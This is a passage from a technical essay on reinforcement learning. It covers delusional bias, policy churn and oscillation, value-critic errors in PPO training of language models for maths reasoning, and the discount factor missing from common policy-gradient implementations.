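
Young and Sutton also point out that Atari games are an easy case for capacity, since a game typically takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes while an agent's network can take up more than 4,000. Capacity would again be a limit for an agent in a world much larger than its network. They also show that related failures occur when an algorithm fits true returns without bootstrapping, so recording the assumptions behind bootstrapped targets can't prevent all such failures.

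A function class can also contain the correct Q-function and still be too small for reliable learning. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, ran a linear version of DQN on a problem with two states and two actions, using a class that contained the optimal Q-function. Of three runs from the same starting parameters, one reached the optimal policy, one settled on a worse policy, and one kept switching between two worse policies. Fu and colleagues suggest that spare capacity helps because a bootstrapping network may have to represent all the Q-functions it passes through during training as well as the final one.

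These experiments suggest that delusional bias matters less when a network has spare capacity, but none of them measures the bias directly in a large network or shows how much capacity a difficult task requires.

### Is the agent a naive planner?

The Q-learner that trained on state 4 first behaves much like the naive hyperbolic agent that passed up the side road. It passes up the 0.3 in state 1 because it values continuing at 2, and it ends up with nothing. Both agents overvalue an early action because they count on later actions they won't take, and correctly forecasting those later actions would have changed their first choice. The Q-learner does this without any discounting, and the same conflict can arise with exponential discounting.

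The comparison doesn't fit every agent with delusional bias. The Q-learner that settled at x = −0.235 values its start state at 0.279, slightly less than the 0.3 it gets, so it doesn't overestimate its return. Instead, the conflicting updates have left it with the wrong ranking of actions in state 4.

Even in the closer case, the Q-learner's preferences don't change. It stops in state 3 although going on would earn it 2 instead of nothing, which is better by the same standard it used in state 1. Forcing it to go on would increase its return as measured from either state, whereas forcing the hyperbolic agent to wait would replace a reward worth 10 with one worth 7.5, by that agent's own weights at the time. A table of exact values would also correct the Q-learner's choice, but the hyperbolic agent would still reverse its own.

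The remedy differs from sophisticated planning. A sophisticated agent has to plan around its later choices because its preferences will change. Here the preferences stay the same, so the method of Lu and colleagues can select all the choices together, subject only to what the function class can represent.

Whether the agent follows its plan also depends on when it makes the plan. Once training ends, its greedy actions are to go on, go on and stop, and it takes those actions. The value of 2 is left over from earlier in training, when x was −2 and going on was still greedy in state 3. An update for state 2 then changed the agent's choice in state 3, although the agent had learned nothing new about the rewards or transitions from state 3 onward. If it had planned its route before that update and acted after it, it would have abandoned the plan without a relevant reason.

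## Greedy choices that flip between learning updates

In the four-state example, an update for state 2 reversed the agent's choice in state 3. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how often such reversals happen in full-sized agents. They sampled states from an agent's stored experience and calculated the share whose greedy action changed after a single update to the agent's network. They called this rapid change policy churn.

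Across 15 Atari games, the share of states whose greedy action changed after a single update averaged about 9% for double DQN and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network. Each double DQN update used only 32 recorded transitions. At 9% per update, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times over the ten million updates of a full training run. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number is about one.

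Much of this change doesn't improve the policy. Late in training, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update, even in Pong, where the agent's play was arguably already optimal.

### How a near tie becomes a flip

Suppose an agent values going left in some state at 10.00 and going right at 9.98. Because all the values share parameters, an update for other states lowers the first value to 9.97 and raises the second to 9.99. The greedy choice switches from left to right, even though neither estimate moved by more than 0.3%. If the original gap had been 1, the same update would not have changed the greedy choice.

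The choice changes less abruptly if the agent picks actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(value/temperature). At a temperature of 1, the same update lowers the probability of going left from 50.5% to 49.5%. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) proved that the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between two such policies is at most twice the largest difference in their action values, divided by the temperature. They used this bound to make separate training runs produce similar behaviour, but it also applies to the values before and after an update.

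Near ties can produce flips even in a table, where actions share no parameters. Following a case that Schaul and colleagues describe, suppose two actions start with values of 0 and have true values of 10 and 10.1. The agent updates them in turn, each time closing a tenth of the remaining gap. The first action rises to 1, the second to 1.01, the first to 1.9, and the second to 1.919. At first, whichever action the agent updated last has the higher value, so the greedy choice switches 45 times before it settles on the second action. If each update closes only a hundredth of the gap, the choice switches 137 times.

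### What drives the churn

Schaul and colleagues tested several possible causes by changing one part of the training at a time:

- **Near ties.** A variant of Q-learning that lowers the values of the non-greedy actions widened the gaps between actions and substantially reduced churn.
- **Redundant actions.** When they gave R2D2 three copies of every action, the flips did not occur mainly between identical copies.
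- **Shifting data.** Churn stayed high when they continued training on data from a fixed policy.
- **Bootstrapping.** It also stayed high when the network learned from observed returns, so contradictory bootstrapped targets can't be the main cause.
- **Depth.** Churn fell sharply when they froze most of the network and trained only a linear function of its features.

Their leading explanation is that churn comes from combining a deep network, in which any update can affect every state and action, with updates that are noisy because of small batches, large learning rates or variable targets. They argue that neither condition is enough alone. The experiments on full-sized agents test the role of the network more directly than the role of noise. In Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball, lowering the learning rate reduced churn after the agent had learned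 to play perfectly, as the explanation predicts.

### Churn as exploration

An agent has to try different actions to find out which are good. Double DQN normally does this by taking a random action 1% of the time. Schaul and colleagues removed the random actions after the first 2% of training, and the agent still learned well in many games. They then had the agent act with an older copy of its network, refreshed only every 7,500 updates, which removed most of the churn from its behaviour. Reducing churn sometimes lowered performance even when the agent still took random actions. When they removed the random actions as well, performance collapsed in most games.

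"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" suggests that churn is useful for exploration because a changed policy stays in place for several decisions, whereas the next greedy action often undoes a single random action. Churn also tends to favour actions that already look nearly best. This helps in games where one bad move is fatal, but it can leave an agent stuck.

Exploration needs far less churn than these agents produce. Refreshing the copy of the network that chooses actions about once every 1,000 updates still gave most of the benefit.

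### Policies that oscillate

A greedy policy can also flip in a regular cycle, which is called policy oscillation. Young and Sutton give an example with five states and no discounting. From A, the agent can go left through B and D or right through C and E. On both paths, the first step gives a reward of 0 and the second gives −1. The last step gives 1 on the left path and 3 on the right, so going left returns 0 and going right returns 2. The approximator assigns one shared value to B and E, and another to C and D.

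The agent repeatedly fits the values to the true returns on its current path, then chooses between left and right by comparing B with C. If it goes left, it learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth 1. Since C shares D's value, going right looks better, and the agent switches. It then learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth 3. Since B shares E's value, going left appears to be worth 3, so the agent switches back. The cycle never ends, even though the agent fits the values on its current path exactly every time.

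Q-learning also oscillated on this problem. Actor-critic agents, which use value estimates (the critic) to train a separate policy (the actor), instead settled on a random mixture of the two paths. The values of B and C are equal when the agent goes right half the time, which gives an average return of 1 rather than 2.

Schaul and colleagues doubt that oscillation explains the churn they measured. Their networks should have had enough capacity to fit almost any value function, and deeper networks had more churn.

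Oscillation is one form of a wider problem. An agent learns accurate values for the states its current policy visits, but its next policy may visit others. The usual solution is to make small policy changes. According to *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (Sandhu and Parr, 2026), the theory at γ = 0.99 guarantees improvement only if less than 0.25% of the action probability shifts in any state, a limit that practical algorithms far exceed. Their alternative keeps the policy under evaluation fixed while a second policy collects data from states the next policy is likely to visit. The agent normally changes the first policy only once its value estimates have settled. Adding this method to PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, matched or improved its results on Atari and simulated robots. In the five-state example, however, more data wouldn't help, because equal amounts from both paths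 would set both shared values to 1.5 and leave the actions tied.

### The chain effect

In an actor-critic agent, unintended changes in either network can cause unintended changes in the other. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) defines value churn as the change an update causes in the values of states and actions outside its training batch, and policy churn as the corresponding change in the policy's outputs.

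When an update to the critic changes its values in states outside the batch, the actor's next update moves in a different direction, because the actor learns to take actions that the critic values highly. That update also changes the actor's choices in states outside its own batch. The critic's bootstrapped targets depend on the actor's next action, so they change too, and the critic learns from them. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the chain effect.

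The CHAIN method draws a second batch of stored states at each update and penalizes the difference between the network's current outputs on that batch and those of its previous version. The penalty can apply to the values, the policy or both.

CHAIN reduced churn and raised the scores of double DQN on simplified Atari games. It also raised the average return of PPO with networks four times the usual width, from 3,014 to 4,917 on a simulated four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 on a humanoid. With two other actor-critic algorithms, penalising policy churn often helped, but penalising value churn made little difference. Tang and Berseth suggest that these algorithms already limit value churn by computing targets from a slowly changing copy of the critic.

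The results are stronger evidence that churn is harmful than that the chain effect causes the harm. Each penalty also improved the scores of IQL, an offline algorithm, in five of six maze tasks, even though the cycle can't occur in IQL because its value networks never use the actor's choices. The gains are compatible with churn's role in exploration, since CHAIN reduces churn without eliminating it.

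### Do the flips count as dynamic inconsistency?

An agent with fixed parameters keeps to its greedy plan, but during training the parameters often change mid-episode. The double DQN agent learns once every four decisions, so it makes ten updates before it reaches a state 40 decisions ahead. Its greedy action in that state may then differ from the one it would have planned 40 decisions earlier.

A flip is dynamically inconsistent only if the agent learned nothing relevant between the two choices. This can be hard to determine, because reprocessing old experience can correct a mistake and evidence about one state can be relevant to similar states. But correction is unlikely to explain most of the late flips in Pong. In the five-state example, the agent turns left because of returns it observed on the right, which are not evidence about the left path. Such a reversal is a dynamic inconsistency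 if it happens between planning and acting.

Noisy updates have no systematic direction, so these flips are hard to plan around, unlike a hyperbolic agent's reversals. In the Atari game Skiing, the policy differed from its starting point almost as much after one update as after 100, which suggests that many choices flip back and forth. If the earlier estimate was as noisy as the later one, holding the agent to its first choice has no clear advantage, and averaging several estimates would make more sense.

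Many flips are also harmless. Schaul and colleagues point out that different policies can have the same value in every state, for example if they differ only while a character is falling and the controls have no effect. An agent can switch between such policies at any time without loss, because they are all worth the same in whatever state it reaches next. In Catch, after the agent had learned to play perfectly, most flips were in states where the choice of action didn't matter.

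Switching between two plans can hurt the agent when they are equally good only at the start. Suppose an agent stands between two exits, each ten steps away and worth 10, with γ = 0.99. After one step to the left, the left exit is worth 10 × 0.99⁹ = 9.14 and the right exit 10 × 0.99¹¹ = 8.95. An update that shifts the estimates by slightly more than this difference can turn the agent around. If this keeps happening, the agent wanders in the middle, when it could have reached either exit in ten steps by sticking to one plan.

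### Learning after deployment

Stopping training ends the churn, but it leaves the agent with whatever policy it has at that moment. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this policy can be considerably worse than the best one the agent had during training. They recommend using separate validation runs to choose which policy to keep.

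If an agent keeps learning after deployment, its greedy choices can keep flipping. A test of its behaviour applies only to its parameters at the time, and a later update for one situation can change its action in another that was tested. Anyone who could predict how its valuations will change might also profit by trading with it.

The closest evidence comes from benchmarks where the task keeps changing. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on sequences such as five levels of a video game, with two million steps on each. As the agents gradually lost their ability to learn new tasks, churn increased. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the network's responses to different inputs becoming more closely linked, so that an update for one input increasingly changes the outputs for others.

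A version of CHAIN raised the combined score on 16 games from 55.0 to 101.8, compared with 70.8 for an agent that started from scratch on every task. This version improved slowly at first on MountainCar, a control task that requires more exploration, possibly because reducing churn also slowed exploration. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* (2026) limits churn through the network's design, adding a fixed pathway beside the trainable one in each layer. This design performed about as well as the leading training methods.

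An operator could also have the agent act with a copy of its network and refresh the copy only between tasks. The agent would then keep the same greedy policy throughout each task, but it couldn't use what it learned during a task until the next one. Its choices could still change from one task to the next for no good reason.

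## Critics that disagree with observed returns in language-model training

Value estimates can also be consistently higher or lower than the returns an agent receives. In Q-learning they tend to be too high, because each target uses the highest of several estimates, which is often one with a positive error. If ten actions are worth the same and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.82 on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) compared DQN's predictions with the returns its trained policies achieved. The predictions were too high in all 49 Atari games, and in two of them the score fell as the estimates rose. The paper's remedy, Double DQN, raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. According to *Deep Double Q-learning*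 (2025), Double DQN removes only part of the bias.

In language-model training, the value function is usually PPO's critic, which helps to train the policy but doesn't pick the actions.

### Critics and advantages for text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. When the model trains on maths problems, a program typically checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. There are no earlier rewards, and γ is usually 1. The value of a state is then the probability that the model will reach a correct answer by continuing from that text.

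PPO makes a token more likely if its estimated advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantage is the expected return after choosing the token, minus the value of the state. PPO usually estimates it by generalized advantage estimation, the method of Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. For each token, the method computes a residual δ, which is the reward plus the critic's next value minus its current value. It then adds up the current and later residuals, with weights that shrink by a factor λ per token (shown here for γ = 1):

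advantage(t) = δ(t) + λδ(t+1) + λ²δ(t+2) + …

Suppose an answer has three tokens, the critic's values before them are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, and the answer is correct, which earns a final reward of 1. The residuals are 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. With λ = 0, these are also the advantages, so PPO makes the second token less likely. With λ = 1, each token's advantage is the sum of the residuals from that token onward, which equals the final reward minus the value before the token. The advantages are then 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, so PPO makes the second token more likely.

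The λ = 0 estimate depends on the critic's values correctly marking the second token as a mistake, while the λ = 1 estimate depends on the outcome of a single answer, which is noisy but correct on average. Schulman and colleagues showed that a λ below 1 biases the policy's updates only if the critic is inaccurate. On simulated robots, they usually got the best results with λ between 0.9 and 0.99.

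### Values with no predictable drift

With γ = 1 and no reward before the end, the Bellman equation requires a state's value to equal the expected value of the next state. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of success, and its next token is equally likely to raise this to 90% or lower it to 30%, which still averages 60%. If the next token were certain to raise the chance to 70%, the chance would already be 70%. A correct critic's values can therefore change sharply from one token to the next, but the average change, given the current text, is zero.

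*When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) gives a short proof of this property. It also proves that the squared changes in value from a state with value P to the final outcome have an expected sum of P(1 − P). Starting from 60%, the expected sum is 0.24, whether the chance of success changes gradually or at a single decisive token.

A critic whose values drift in a predictable direction is wrong, but a critic can also be wrong without drifting. If it gives every text a value of 0.6, its Bellman error is zero at every token before the last, however much the true chance of success varies. This is another case where small Bellman errors can occur alongside large value errors. Language-model critics have shown both predictable drift and errors without drift.

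### A critic that undervalues early tokens

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) investigated why PPO often failed on problems that require long reasoning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its scores fell. The program that checked the answers did not score their length, so the team looked for the cause in the advantages.

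The team traced the problem to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, which is trained to score complete answers but not unfinished text. A reward model tends to give lower scores to text that is further from complete. As a critic, it therefore undervalues early states, and its values drift upwards as the answer proceeds. This drift makes the residuals positive on average, even for tokens that have no effect on the chance of success. In their measurements, the advantages of the earliest tokens had the largest upward bias.

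Suppose the model's true chance of success is 0.8 throughout, but the critic's value starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.01 per token until it reaches 0.8 after 60 tokens. Every token's true advantage is 0, but with λ = 0.95 the average estimated advantage is about 0.19 for the first token, 0.13 for the 41st and 0 from the 61st on.

Now suppose the model could also answer immediately, with a 50% chance of being right. The estimated advantage of doing so is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, compared with 0.19 for starting to reason, so PPO would favour the immediate answer even though it is less likely to be correct. The immediate answer gets full credit for exceeding the critic's low estimate, while reasoning gets most of its credit from later residuals, which λ shrinks. With λ = 1, the estimated advantage of reasoning would be 0.6, and PPO would favour it instead.

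The same λ also slows the critic's correction. PPO normally trains the critic towards the estimated advantage plus the current value. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the target for a token 100 steps before the end. Almost all of that target comes from the critic's own later estimates, so the observed outcome has little direct influence on early values.

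### Two remedies and their results

Yuan and colleagues made two changes and called the resulting method VC-PPO. Before training the policy, they held it fixed and trained the critic on the observed outcomes of the policy's answers. During the main training, they set λ to 1 for the critic's targets, so that the reward reaches every token at full weight, and to 0.95 for the policy's advantages, to limit noise.

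They argue that using separate λ values adds no bias to the policy's updates. This is true of the critic's value at the current token, which the method subtracts, but when the policy's λ is below 1, the advantages also contain the critic's values at later tokens. Schulman and colleagues' result implies that errors in those later values still bias the policy. Training the critic on full returns reduces this bias but does not remove it.

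With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the score on AIME, a US maths competition, rose from 5.6% to 41.9%. The reported rise to 49.0% is larger partly because it compares runs with that limit to runs with a limit of about 16,000 tokens.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) kept both changes and added five more. One sets the policy's λ from the answer's length l in tokens, using λ = 1 − 1/(0.05l). This gives 0.95 for an answer of 400 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000, so in a long answer each advantage draws on residuals from hundreds of later tokens instead of about 20. The other four weight all tokens equally, allow larger increases in a token's probability, imitate correct answers directly, and sample more answers for each of fewer problems.

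The table gives AIME scores in per cent. GRPO and DAPO are methods without a critic.

| Method | Yuan and colleagues, 8,000 tokens | Yue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without critic pretraining | – | 11 |
| Full method with one λ for policy and critic | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method without length-adapted λ | – | 45 |
| Method without a critic | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO) |
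| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |

Critic pretraining made the largest difference in VAPO. Without it, answers again became very short. But more pretraining did not always raise the score. In a comparison by Yuan and colleagues, the score after 100 steps of policy training was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The critic may have begun to overfit by 150 steps.

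With the critic's λ fixed at 1, the policy did best with a λ of 0.99, scoring 41.9%, compared with 34.3% at 0.9 and 29.4% at 1. Once the critic had learned from full returns, relying partly on its later values helped the policy, even though those values were still imperfect.

### Critics that stay flat

A critic can match the average outcome of an answer without tracking how the expected outcome changes within it. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut off each of 64 answers at 19 intermediate points. From each point, they had the model finish the answer 128 to 256 times and used the share of correct results to estimate the true value. These estimates often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points while the critic's values hardly changed, a pattern they call value flattening.

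In one example from *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model wrongly gave x = 0 as the only solution partway through a trigonometry problem. Its chance of success dropped by 0.992, but the critic's value rose by 0.036. Over many such intervals, the critic predicted the direction of the change correctly 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, no better than chance. These two studies share some authors, but a separate group at Peking University and Tencent also found almost no correlation between local changes in a PPO critic's values and the true changes.

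Li and colleagues attribute the flattening partly to the critic's loss. With γ = λ = 1, every token in an answer has the same target, the final reward R. Let v(t) be the critic's value at token t and m the average of these values over the answer. The error at each token can be split into two parts, v(t) − R = (v(t) − m) + (m − R). Squaring this and averaging over the answer gives

average of (v(t) − R)² = (m − R)² + average of (v(t) − m)²

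The cross term disappears because the deviations from m sum to zero. The last term is the variance of the critic's values within the answer, so for a given average, the loss is lowest when all the values are equal. For example, values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give a loss of 0.31 whether the answer is right or wrong, while a constant 0.5 gives 0.25.

This penalty can't explain the flattening by itself, because over many answers the true values still give the lowest expected loss. Suppose every answer starts with a 50% chance of success, and halfway through, the chance becomes either 100% or 0%. An accurate critic outputs 0.5 in the first half and 1 or 0 in the second, for an average loss of 0.125. A constant 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The accurate critic has a variance penalty of 0.0625, but its total loss is still lower because its values are closer to the outcome on average. The penalty favours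 a flat critic only if the network can't yet distinguish promising texts from failing ones.

Li and colleagues propose a second cause, which helps explain why the network has trouble doing so. Neighbouring states differ by one token and share all the earlier text, so the critic represents them similarly. An update for one state then pushes the values of its neighbours in the same direction. Since PPO applies the loss at every token, it repeats nearly the same update many times.

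They also tested a critic on FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The game let them compare the critic's values with the true value of every square. As they enlarged the grid, the critic's values became smoother and less accurate. However, they kept the training settings fixed, so the critic may have just needed more training on the larger grids.

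### Training the critic on fewer tokens

If near-identical updates are part of the problem, training the critic on fewer, widely spaced tokens should help. Li and colleagues applied the critic's loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, and also at 95% for long answers. They left the policy's training method unchanged and called the result SP3O.

Compared with standard PPO, SP3O reduced the critic's squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. These errors are relative to each answer's average, so they measure how well the critic follows changes within an answer. The average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 48.5% to 50.5% for one with 8 billion.

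The benefit depended on both the number and the position of the tokens. With three randomly placed tokens, the smaller model scored 36.6%, slightly below standard PPO. This suggests that applying the variance penalty to fewer tokens isn't enough, and that spacing them out is important. Using 16 or 64 tokens instead of three also removed most of the benefit.

Wang and colleagues changed the critic's structure instead. Their critic outputs a change in the log-odds of success at each token and adds these changes up, which is how Bayes' rule updates a probability as new evidence arrives. With the policy held fixed, this raised the share of correctly predicted directions only from 50.7% to 52.7%. In full training runs, maths scores were still 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than with PPO for the two main models, so direction accuracy measures only part of what makes a critic useful.

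### Showing the critic other answers

Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, gave the critic more information. For each problem, the model writes eight answers, and a program marks each one right or wrong. When the critic evaluates an answer, it also receives two of the others with their marks, normally one correct and one incorrect. The policy never receives this extra context, so the deployed model works as usual.

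The other answers make the current answer's true chance of success easier to estimate but don't change it. A critic that can't solve the problem itself can still compare the current reasoning with a successful attempt and a failed one.

Liang and colleagues checked the critics' values by sampling 256 continuations from each of several points in the answers. At the last point, the mean squared error was about 0.05 for their critic and 0.15 for a standard PPO critic. A constant guess of 0.5 has an error of at most 0.25. The standard critic's error generally grew through the answer, although the outcome should become easier to predict. This fits with value flattening, since the true values move towards 0 or 1 while a flat critic's values stay in between.

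Their critic also followed local changes better, but its correlation with the true changes was only about 0.2 in the main reasoning steps. The average maths score rose from 43.5% to 50.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 47.9% to 51.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Removing the marks from the extra answers eliminated most of the gain, so the critic was using the contrast between success and failure.

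### How critic errors affect the policy

With λ = 1, an inaccurate critic doesn't change the average direction of the policy's updates. If the critic's value for a state is 0.3 too low, the advantage of every possible next token is 0.3 too high. Because the probabilities of these tokens must add up to 1, raising all their advantages equally has no effect on average. In any one batch, though, the increase applies only to the sampled tokens, so *Le Critique* (2026) describes the gradient as noisier but not biased. Li and colleagues add that PPO reuses each batch for several updates and limits how far each token's probability can move, so the errors can affect its actual updates in other ways.

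With λ below 1, the advantage includes later value estimates that depend on which token the model chose, so errors in those estimates can make the wrong token look better however much data the model trains on. VC-PPO addressed an error of this kind. The flat critics of Li and colleagues and of Liang and colleagues were trained with λ = 1, where the main problem is noise.

The choice of training data can also make a critic wrong. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when answers that hit the length limit are discarded. Suppose half of all answers hit the limit and fail, and 80% of the rest are correct. A critic trained only on finished answers learns a value of 0.8, but the true success rate is 0.4. If the policy's training also ignores the unfinished answers, nothing discourages the model from hitting the limit. To remedy this, Zhou and colleagues discard these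 answers only when training the policy and keep them for the critic.

### Training without a critic

GRPO avoids these problems by having no critic. It samples several answers to the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 and the others get −0.25, before rescaling. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including any mistaken tokens in a correct answer.

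*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, but that interest has since revived. Its comparison of more than 1,200 training runs found that PPO generally does better with few answers per update and that GRPO catches up as the number grows. On short maths problems, GRPO needed about 1,000 answers per update to overtake a PPO variant that relied heavily on its critic. On long tasks in a computer terminal, it needed about 2,000 just to match PPO. With one answer per problem, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) matched or exceeded group-based methods, and it concludes that critics are not an inherent weakness if their targets, inputs and output range fit together.

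### Reading preferences off a critic

A deployed language model picks its tokens from the policy, and developers can discard the critic after training, so the critic is a poor record of what the model wants. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, found that existing actor-critic methods for language models use the critic only to reduce noise in training. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues paired a 4-billion-parameter policy with a separate critic of 0.6 billion parameters, and models trained with GRPO have no critic.

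A contradictory critic can't make the deployed model abandon a plan, because the model runs without the critic. The critic's errors during training can still have lasting effects on the policy, such as a tendency to answer too briefly.

Even during training, a critic's value is a forecast of the reward the policy will receive. The trigonometry critic made a bad forecast when its value didn't fall after the false claim, but this isn't evidence that the model was indifferent to the mistake. A correct critic's value would have fallen only because the expected reward had dropped, with no change in the model's preferences. Forecasts about whole answers are somewhat more reliable than those about single steps. Near the end of an answer, the standard critic in Liang and colleagues' study valued a successful answer above an unsuccessful one about 78% of the time.

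A drifting critic could make a model seem to have dynamically inconsistent preferences. In the earlier example, the critic's value rose from 0.20 to 0.21 after the first token and from 0.79 to 0.80 after the 60th. Someone who mistook this rise for discounting would infer a discount factor of 0.20/0.21 = 0.95 at the start and 0.79/0.80 = 0.99 later. A discount factor that varies with distance from the reward implies preference reversals, but the training used γ = 1 throughout. The variation came entirely from starting the critic as a copy of a reward model.

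The critic's errors would matter more directly if a developer used the critic at deployment to choose between continuations. The system could then plan with the critic's values but act on the policy's probabilities. Disagreements between the two could produce the same kind of reversal as in an Atari agent that plans by lookahead but acts directly on its Q-values.

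## Actors and critics that discount the future differently

Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, but actor-critic agents for games and simulated robots normally use a γ below 1. Standard code then applies the discounting fully in the critic but only partly in the actor.

Suppose the aim is to maximise the discounted return from the start of an episode, with γ = 0.99. A reward at step 510 has a weight of 0.99⁵¹⁰ in that return. The critic's estimate at step 500 discounts the same reward by only ten steps, because it measures the return from step 500 onward. To convert the critic's estimate into its effect on the return from the start, the actor has to multiply it by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. The policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to change an actor's parameters to raise its expected return, therefore includes a factor of γᵗ:

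update = expected sum over steps t of [γᵗ × Q(state, action) × direction that makes the action more likely]

Common implementations omit the factor γᵗ, so the update at step 500 gets a weight of 1, which is about 150 times too large when γ = 0.99. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO. All eight omitted the factor, and only one of the accompanying papers pointed this out.

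### What each version optimises

With the factor, the actor follows the gradient of the discounted return from the start of the episode. A mistake at step 500 that reduces the reward by 10 lowers this return by only 0.07, so training does little to improve the actor's behavior late in a long episode.

Without the factor, the same mistake counts as a loss of 10. Nota and Thomas showed that the update without the factor is a weighted sum of the gradients of state values, with a weight of 1 on the start state and 1 − γ on each later state. At step t, the start state's value contributes a fraction γᵗ of the update, and the later states visited up to then contribute the other 1 − γᵗ. In an episode of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, the later states have a combined weight of 9.99.

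The same weights turn discounted values into an undiscounted return. In the three-state chain with γ = 0.9, the values were 9.9, 11 and 10, and 9.9 + 0.1 × 11 + 0.1 × 10 = 12, which is the sum of the rewards 0, 2 and 10. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) proved that this holds in general. The usual update is still not the gradient of the undiscounted return, because it ignores how a change of policy affects which states the agent visits. The resulting error is at most proportional to 1 − γ. If γ rises towards 1 at a suitable rate as the learning rate falls, the method regains the standard convergence guarantees for the undiscounted return.

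### An update without an objective

At a fixed γ below 1, the usual update need not be the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas proved this with a two-state problem in which the agent gets a reward of 1 on the second step if it picks the first action in both states. Let p and q be the probabilities of picking that action in the first and second state. The discounted return is γpq, so its slope is γq with respect to p and γp with respect to q. The usual update drops the factor of γ at the second step, so it has γq for the first slope but p for the second.

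No function has these two slopes. With γ = 0.9, the slope is 0.9q in p and p in q. If both probabilities start at 0.2, raising p to 0.8 adds 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.108, and then raising q to 0.8 adds 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Lowering p back to 0.2 subtracts 0.432, and lowering q back to 0.2 subtracts 0.12. The changes add up to 0.036, but a function's changes would add up to zero because both probabilities are back where they started.

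This doesn't necessarily harm the agent. In this problem both slopes are positive, so the usual update still raises both probabilities towards 1, their values under the best policy. The proof concerns exact average updates on data from the current policy, so it doesn't directly cover algorithms that reuse old data or add other terms.

### Separate actions, shared parameters

If the agent stores its policy in a table, the missing factor changes how fast it learns in each state but not what it should learn there, because multiplying a state's update by a positive number leaves its direction unchanged. Under exponential discounting, a single policy is also best from every state, so improving the choice in a late state never requires a worse choice in an early one.

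*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proved that the usual update converges to the best discounted return in this setting if updates are exact and an episode can start in any state. It built on *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2021), which showed that policy updates can weight states in many ways and still reach the optimum. The main requirement is that the total weight on each state grows without limit.

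The usual update can even be faster than the correct one. For a common type of tabular policy, Wang and colleagues derived the eventual ratio of the usual update's error to the correct update's error when both use the same step size and normalised weights. The ratio equals the average, over all states, of the state's share of the correct weights divided by its share of the agent's visits, both under the best policy. If the correct shares of two states are 80% and 20% and the agent's visits split 60% to 40%, the ratio is (0.8/0.6 + 0.2/0.4)/2 = 0.92, so the usual update has the smaller error. If the visits split 90% to 10%, the ratio is 1.44.

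When states share parameters, improving the choice in one state can worsen the choice in another, and the weights decide which state wins. Nota and Thomas give an extreme example with γ = 0 and a single parameter, which sets the probability of the first action in every state. Each episode has three rewards:

| | Always the first action | Always the second action |
|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1 | −1 |
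| Second reward | −2 | 2 |
| Third reward | 100 | −100 |
| Total | 99 | −99 |

With γ = 0, only the first reward counts towards the discounted return, so the correct update favours the first action. The usual update also gives full weight to the second state, where the critic counts only the immediate reward. The critic's estimate for the second action is 4 higher there, which outweighs the first action's advantage of 2 in the start state. The agent learns to take the second action everywhere, which is the worst possible policy for both the discounted and the undiscounted return. Nota and Thomas write that long problems can produce similar failures with γ at 0.99 or higher.

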